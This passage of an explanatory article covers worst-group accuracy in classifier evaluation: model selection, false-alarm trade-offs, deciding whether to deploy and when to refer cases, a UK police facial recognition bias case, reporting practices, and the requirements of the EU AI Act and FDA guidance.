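| Highest average of the class accuracies | −4.4 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| Highest AUC | −12.2 | −10.4 | −8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −15.0 |

Choosing models by worst-class accuracy instead of overall accuracy recovers 13.2 of the 15 points without any group labels. This is probably the easiest improvement for a developer to make. It works because the weakest group often belongs to the class that the model predicts too rarely, so raising accuracy on that class tends to raise accuracy on the group.

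Choosing a model by its worst-class accuracy works less well when the weak group is a small part of its class. If a model is 95% accurate on blond women and 40% on blond men, who make up 6% of the blond people in CelebA, its accuracy on the blond class is still 91.7%. That may be why the loss on CelebA was larger. A few dozen labelled cases from a suspected weak group would be a useful check.

Overall measures still lead to bad choices in newer experiments. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) selected a setting without group labels by taking the one with the lowest average validation loss. Compared with a matched run that continued training, the selected setting had overall accuracy 2.1 points higher but worst-group accuracy 12.6 points lower (confidence interval 3.7 to 21.6).

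Selecting a model by its worst-group accuracy doesn't help much if every candidate does badly on its worst group. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tests a method that ignores groups during training, using worst-group accuracy on validation data to tune it. The method had the highest overall accuracy in the comparison, 89.9%, but only 18.5% accuracy on the worst group.

A developer who plans to rebalance the final layer should compare versions afterwards. *ProME* (2026) points out that the version with the best worst-group accuracy before this step may not be the best after it. A method can also use groups it has inferred in place of real ones, as GEORGE does. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses accuracy on inferred groups to decide when to stop. It reached 93.7% on the worst group of U-MNIST, even though accuracy on inferred groups reflected the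 true ranking less reliably on that dataset.

Choosing a model by its worst-group figure can backfire when the validation groups are small, because the figure is noisy. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compared tuning for total loss with tuning for worst-group loss in a simulation designed to make the two conflict. With 26,000 training points, tuning for worst-group loss lowered that loss. With 260, it gave one of the methods a higher worst-group loss than tuning for total loss did.

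Having many groups causes a similar problem. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built image datasets with 400 groups each by combining 20 subjects with 20 artistic styles. With many groups, choosing settings by average accuracy on the few worst groups gave better final worst-group accuracy than choosing by accuracy on the single worst group. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the number of groups, so the best method on Waterbirds, which has four groups, may not be the best on a dataset with a different number of groups.

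### When a better worst group means more false alarms

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model finds 50 of them and raises 18 false alarms, and another finds 85 and raises 135:

| | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on ill patients | 50% | 85% |
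| Accuracy on healthy patients | 98% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| Precision of "ill" | 74% | 39% |

The second model is far better by worst-class accuracy, but most of its alarms are false. Lowering the first model's alarm threshold could have the same effect. Some of the large gains on datasets with a rare class, such as CheXpert, may amount to no more than a change in threshold. To check, a developer can set both models' thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate on healthy patients, then compare how many ill patients each model finds in every group.

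## Deciding whether to deploy when errors are costly

The best available model may still not be good enough to use. A hospital may find that its best classifier is wrong on three in ten of the hardest cases. It then has to decide whether to use the classifier for all patients, some or none. There are three main arguments for asking for worst-group accuracy first: the mix of groups in deployment is unknown or will change, errors fall repeatedly on the same people, and a classifier can meet a required minimum accuracy on average but miss it on the cases where accuracy matters most.

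### An unknown mix

In a June 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues point out that the share of ill patients in practice may differ from the share in the test set and can be impossible to predict. The same is true of the share of hard cases. In the running example, the 96% model has an error rate of 30% on the hard tenth of cases and 1.1% on the rest, while the 95% model has an error rate of 5% on both. The 96% model makes fewer errors only if hard cases make up less than about 13.5% of all cases.

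A buyer who is unsure of the mix can still use expected cost. Errors rise linearly with the share of hard cases, so only the buyer's average estimate of that share matters. If 5% and 30% seem equally likely, the average is 17.5%. At that share, the 96% model would make about 617 errors per 10,000 cases and the 95% model would make 500, so the buyer should choose the 95% model. This calculation needs the error rate in each group, which overall accuracy doesn't provide. An unknown mix is therefore a good reason to publish each group's error rate, but not to judge a classifier by its worst group alone.

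Averaging over possible mixes works less well if harm grows faster than the number of errors. Suppose a clinic can trace and correct 500 mistakes per 10,000 cases. The 96% model would make 256 errors if 5% of cases were hard, which the clinic could handle, but 978 if 30% were hard, which it could not. Averaging also doesn't help a hospital that turns out to have the difficult mix. Cabitza and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of plausible disease rates, and a developer can do the same for the share of hard cases.

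### Errors on the same people

Suppose a classifier classifies one scan per person per year for ten years, and its errors in different years are independent. If the error rate were 4% for everyone, about 0.6% of people would get three or more wrong results. In a group with a 30% error rate, 62% would.

Whether errors recur like this depends on what makes a case hard. A metal implant stays with the patient, but anyone can have a blurred scan, and that patient's next scan will probably be sharp. An evaluator who has several cases from each person can check whether the errors cluster in the same people.

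Repeated errors on the same people also have to be worse than the same number of errors spread over more people. For a spam filter, they mostly aren't. For cancer screening, they can be much worse, because a tumour that the classifier misses three years in a row has three years to grow, whereas three patients with one miss each would probably get a correct result the following year. Some people would also consider it unfair for the same people to bear repeated errors, even if the total harm were the same.

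### A minimum met only on average

If a contract requires 95% accuracy overall, a model with 96% accuracy passes even if it scores only 70% on a hard tenth of the data. To prevent this, the contract can set a minimum for every listed group, but it then needs a third verdict besides pass and fail for groups with too few examples to decide. For example, a group with 48 correct answers out of 50 has a measured accuracy of 96% and a 95% confidence interval from 86.5% to 98.9%. A 90% minimum falls inside that interval, so the result doesn't show whether the model meets it.

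Even a good classifier needs many cases to pass. If its true accuracy on the group is 95%, the lower end of the interval has a roughly even chance of being above 90% with 140 test cases, and about a 90% chance with 300. Until it passes, the cautious choice is to handle the group as if the classifier had failed on it.

One objection is that a rule that looks only at the worst group ignores how many people the other groups contain. Suppose a group makes up 1% of 10,000 patients, and a hospital can choose between these models:

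| | Accuracy on the 1% | Accuracy on the rest | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 80% | 98% | 218 |
| Model B | 81% | 82% | 1,801 |

Model B has the higher worst-group accuracy, but it makes only one fewer mistake in the small group and 1,584 more on everyone else. Few people would choose it, whatever they think about fairness. A rule that limits only the gap between groups is even easier to abuse, because a developer can meet it by lowering accuracy on the groups with higher accuracy, without helping anyone.

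Setting a minimum accuracy for every group avoids most of this. The buyer rules out any option that falls below the minimum for some group, then picks the one with the lowest expected cost of the rest. If the minimum were 80%, both models would pass and the hospital would choose A. The buyer still has to justify the minimum, and poor accuracy on a very small group could rule out a system that helps everyone else. The hospital can avoid that by using the classifier only for the groups where it meets the minimum.

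### When expected cost is enough

Expected cost alone is enough to decide whether to deploy when the mix of cases is known, the losses are small, and it doesn't matter who bears them. Suppose a delivery company uses the 96% model to sort parcels. Each mistake costs £2 to put right, so the 400 mistakes expected in 10,000 parcels cost £800. The company pays for all of them, so nobody needs protection from a cluster of mistakes in one type of parcel.

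The company should still measure accuracy by group. If checking a parcel by hand costs 50p and the checkers make no mistakes, checking the hard tenth costs £500 and saves £600. Checking a random tenth costs the same but finds only 40 of the 400 errors and saves £80.

### The break-even point for referral

The same calculation applies to sending patients to a doctor. Let e be the classifier's error rate on a group, h the human error rate on the same cases, C the cost of an error and R the cost of a referral. Referring the group is worthwhile when

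(e − h) × C > R

In the hard tenth, e is 30%. If the doctors make no mistakes, 1,000 referrals remove 300 of the classifier's 400 errors, which is one error for every 3.3 referrals. Referral then pays if an error costs more than 3.3 times as much as a referral. Human errors raise this figure:

| Human error rate on the hard tenth | Errors avoided by 1,000 referrals | Referral pays if an error costs more than |
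| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 300 | 3.3 referrals |
| 5% | 250 | 4 referrals |
| 10% | 200 | 5 referrals |
| 20% | 100 | 10 referrals |
| 30% | 0 | It never pays |

On the other nine tenths, even perfect doctors would need 90 referrals to avoid one error.

A hospital can decide which cases to refer without knowing what share of its cases are hard, because the condition doesn't include that share. The share does affect the workload. If it is 30% instead of 10%, the hospital needs 3,000 referrals per 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, and hurried doctors may make more mistakes. The hospital can track the share without new labels, because a measurement alone determines whether a case counts as hard.

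Referral is possible here because the software can identify a hard case before anyone knows the right answer, by checking whether a measurement lies in some range. It can't refer "patients who are ill" or a subset that a search assembled from the classifier's errors, because identifying those cases requires the right answers.

### When errors have different costs

So far every error has had the same cost, which is rarely true in medicine. Cabitza and colleagues recommend reporting net benefit, which counts the ill patients a model finds and subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

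net benefit = (ill patients found − w × false alarms) / all patients

Here w is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding an ill patient. It is calculated from the lowest probability of illness at which a doctor would act. If that probability is 10% for ordering a biopsy, the doctor accepts up to nine false alarms for each cancer found, so w is 1/9.

The two models at the end of the previous section were tested on 1,000 patients. The first found 50 ill patients with 18 false alarms, and the second found 85 with 135 false alarms. With w = 1/9, their net benefits are 48 and 70 per 1,000 patients, so the second is better. With w = 1/2, they are 41 and 17.5, so the first is better. Cabitza and colleagues argue that such thresholds reflect value judgments, and that articles should state which trade-offs the developers made. The usual cut-off of 50% rarely matches the trade-off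 doctors face.

Referral can also lower the total number of errors while leaving a high error rate in one class. Suppose that only 200 of the 9,000 easier cases are ill patients, and that all 100 errors there are missed illnesses. The classifier is 98.9% accurate on these cases but misses half of the ill patients. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) studies classifiers that may decline to answer but must keep the error rate for each class within a separate limit, which would rule out this outcome.

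### Four ways to use the classifier

A hospital can use the classifier for everyone, refer the hard cases, restrict the classifier to some patients, or not deploy it. Suppose that doctors are wrong on 5% of the hard cases and 1% of the rest, and that reading any case costs them the same as a referral. The last three columns give the total cost for 10,000 cases, counted in referrals, for three different costs of an error:

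| Option | Errors | Cases read by doctors | Error costs 2 | Error costs 20 | Error costs 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier for every case | 400 | 0 | 800 | 8,000 | 400,000 |
| Classifier, with the hard tenth referred | 150 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 4,000 | 151,000 |
| No classifier | 140 | 10,000 | 10,280 | 12,800 | 150,000 |

Referral is the best of these options when an error is between 4 and 900 times as bad as a referral. The upper limit is sensitive to small changes because it depends on a difference of ten errors. If doctors were wrong on 1.2% of the easier cases instead of 1%, they would make 158 errors without the classifier, and referral would be better than not deploying it, however bad an error is.

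The lower limit is much more stable. With 300 errors in 1,000 hard test cases, the 95% interval for the classifier's error rate runs from 27.2% to 32.9%, which puts the break-even point between 3.6 and 4.5 referrals. With 30 errors in 100 cases, the break-even point would be between 2.9 and 5.9. A small test is therefore enough if an error is as bad as about 20 referrals, but not if it is as bad as about four.

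To restrict use, the hospital or the developer excludes the hard cases from the start. The classifier makes 100 errors on the other 9,000 cases, and the excluded patients get whatever care is available without it. If a doctor reads their scans at the same cost, the result is the same as referral. If they would otherwise wait months for a reading or never get one, a classifier that is right 70% of the time may be better than nothing, as long as its users know how often it is wrong.

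Restriction works best for groups that staff can easily recognise, such as children or patients scanned on an older machine. It also suits groups for which there is no evidence yet. It works less well if the hard cases look like the others, because busy staff may use the classifier for them anyway.

The comparison with not deploying also has to be realistic. The bottom row assumes that doctors are available to read every scan. In a clinic with no radiologist, most scans would get no expert reading without the model, so the relevant error rate is that of whoever makes the decision now.

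### Errors that nobody can avoid

*Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification* (2024) points out that some errors are unavoidable in regions where classes overlap. A developer may therefore object that it is unfair to reject a classifier for making them.

*Classification at the Accuracy Limit* (2022) defines the best achievable accuracy by imagining a classifier that knows exactly how likely each class is to produce each set of measurements. It always picks the most probable class. If there are K equally common classes, its accuracy is

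(1/K) × sum over all readings x of the largest P(x | class)

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous measurements. Suppose half the patients in a region are ill, and a test can read low, medium or high:

| | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patients | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Healthy patients | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The best possible accuracy is ½ × (60% + 30% + 60%) = 75%. A classifier with 70% accuracy in this region is only five points below that limit, so a better model would help little. In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities, so the developer has to estimate them from data.

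The limit is a fair standard for judging the developer's work, but it doesn't make the errors less harmful to patients. Doctors' error rate on the same cases is usually more useful for deciding whether to deploy. If doctors are also wrong 30% of the time, referring these cases to them gains nothing, and the hospital should consider a different test. If they are wrong 5% of the time, perhaps because they know the patient's history, most of the classifier's errors are avoidable in practice.

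This comparison has to use the hard cases, because doctors' average error rate on all patients can be misleading. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI system that screened for breast cancer better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. The researchers couldn't easily explain why. A hospital that used both the system and radiologists would probably find more cancers than the overall comparison suggested.

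Measured human error rates also depend on where the labels come from. Cabitza and colleagues note that many datasets rely on a single expert's opinion, although experts often disagree. A doctor whose own diagnoses serve as the labels will appear to make no mistakes. Using biopsy results or later diagnoses as the labels gives a fairer comparison.

### Failures outside the tested groups

An untested subset may have lower accuracy than the worst one tested. After the hospital refers the hard tenth of cases, the classifier makes 100 errors on the remaining 9,000. If an untested subtype made up 5% of these cases, or 450, its accuracy could be as low as 77.8%, which would happen if it contained all 100 errors.

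The tested figures are still useful, since the 70% was a real result the hospital could act on. But it would be wrong to label a system "safe in the worst case" just because it passed on every listed group.

The hospital can reduce the remaining risk by continuing to check the classifier after deployment, as Cabitza and colleagues recommend. For example, doctors could read a random one in 20 of the cases that the classifier handles alone. They would check 450 of the 9,000 cases and find about five of the 100 errors. Five errors are too few to show a pattern, so the hospital should record them and look for patterns once it has more. It should also watch for groups that become more common after the launch.

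### Face searches on the Police National Database

British police have used a facial recognition system whose excellent overall accuracy hid a serious failure. They compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*) and run about 25,000 searches a month (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*).

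The National Physical Laboratory tested the software then in use, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The 99.9% success rate given in the first section covers only searches for people who were in the database, so it doesn't measure false matches for people who weren't. At the lower match threshold, false matches were nearly 250 times as common for Black women as for White subjects. The false match rate for Asian subjects was 4%.

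Even a breakdown by ethnicity could have understated the problem. The 5.5% rate for Black subjects is an average of 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, which implies that slightly more than half of those test searches were for women. If women made up only a tenth of the Black people in actual searches, the average would be about 1.4%, even though the software would be just as unreliable for Black women.

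According to Wilding and Boffey, police forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The laboratory's test shows such a trade-off, since the higher threshold removed the false matches but also made the software miss some people who were in the database.

Expected loss alone is a poor guide because the harms aren't interchangeable. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, while a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion. The police forces that chose the setting benefited from extra leads and didn't suffer the harm of false matches. Because officers check every candidate, many false matches probably go no further, but the test results don't show how often police questioned the wrong person.

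Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, said it was disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the government asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review how police use the technology. Publishing a table of false matches by ethnicity and sex would have let outsiders raise the issue before the forces chose a setting.

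### What a report should contain

Someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier needs enough detail to repeat these calculations with their own mix and costs. Burnell and colleagues recommend breaking results down by any feature that people expect, or have found, to affect performance, and explaining how the evaluators combined the results into averages. For the running example, the main table of a report might look like this, with a fourth group added:

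| Group | Share of test set | Correct / cases | Accuracy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 100% | 9,600 / 10,000 | 96.0% | 95.6–96.4% |
| Measurement in the hard range | 10% | 700 / 1,000 | 70.0% | 67.1–72.8% |
| Measurement outside it | 90% | 8,900 / 9,000 | 98.9% | 98.7–99.1% |
| Patients with an implant | 0.2% | 19 / 20 | 95.0% | 76.4–99.1% |

A reader can see at once that the worst measured accuracy is 70%, that it applies to a tenth of the test set, and that the result for implants is too uncertain to rely on. The counts also let readers combine groups and calculate their own intervals. Besides the table, the report should state:

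- who chose the groups, when, and whether they had already seen any results
- which groups the evaluators considered but couldn't test, and why
- how many groups and combinations they examined, including any automated search
- whether they confirmed the worst figure on new cases
- recall and false alarms for each group, at the threshold that users will apply
- the human error rate on the same cases, and the source of the labels
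- where the test cases came from and how the expected deployment mix differs

Readers need the number of groups to allow for chance in the lowest result, a correction that Burnell and colleagues also recommend.

A short version of this information can go in a model card, a brief document published with a model that covers its intended uses and its results for different groups. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed these cards in 2019. A card is convenient for a doctor or purchasing manager, but it contains only the breakdowns its writer chose.

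Developers can solve that problem by publishing the system's result on every test case, together with the label and any recorded features, as Burnell and colleagues ask them to do. A hospital could then measure accuracy for a group that the developer never considered, or compare two classifiers on the same patients. Such results are rarely available. In a 2018 analysis that Burnell and colleagues cite, only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences reported their results in full.

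Publishing item-level results is practical for many tests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* presents an archive of 10 million model responses to 155,000 test items. Medical records are harder to share because a rare combination of features can identify a patient. A developer could instead give regulators and independent researchers access to them under a confidentiality agreement.

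### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act has two separate requirements on accuracy for groups, both for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the text as at 27 July 2026, covers the instructions that providers must supply to organisations using their systems. The instructions must state the system's level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also give its performance for specific persons or groups, but only "when appropriate".

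The second requirement concerns the technical file that shows a system complies with the law. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the file must include the system's accuracy for the specific persons or groups on which it is meant to be used, as well as its overall accuracy. It must also include signed and dated test reports and an explanation of why the chosen measures suit the system. A hospital that buys the system may see less detail than the authorities do, so it should ask the provider for the group figures.

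Neither text sets a minimum accuracy for any group, requires results for intersecting groups, or specifically requires the worst result. Both refer to groups of persons, which doesn't clearly cover scanner types or unlabelled disease subtypes. The provider would still have to disclose a known weakness on a particular scanner, because it would count as a circumstance that affects accuracy. Providers that never look for such weaknesses could claim not to know of them, although the word "foreseeable" limits that excuse.

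These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. By October 2026, only the one on quality management had appeared, so providers still had no official standard for measuring accuracy.

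The amendment that postponed the duties also makes some group testing easier. Evaluators need to know people's ethnicity or health to compare accuracy between such groups, but EU law restricts the use of these data. An exception for detecting and correcting bias previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends it to the organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems. Evaluators can use the exception only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Smaller companies can also use a simplified form for the technical file. The Commission may limit some of the Act's duties for products whose own safety laws give at least equal protection.

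The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, warns in draft guidance from January 2025 that acceptable results in some subgroups can hide worse results in others if the evaluation covers only the whole population. A device that performs badly in a subgroup may be unsafe for those patients, and the FDA may then approve it for a narrower population, which corresponds to the option of restricting use.

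The draft recommends that a device's labelling describe its performance by patient characteristics such as sex, age, race and disease severity, as well as by location and data-collection equipment. Every estimate should have a confidence interval. If users can choose between thresholds, the developer should give subgroup results for each one. The labelling should also mention known limitations, for example that the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of the disease. The FDA suggests that test data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and offers a model card as an optional format.

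None of this is binding, and the final version will also contain recommendations rather than rules. The FDA had ranked finalising the document as a second-tier priority on a list of planned guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now in the top tier for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.
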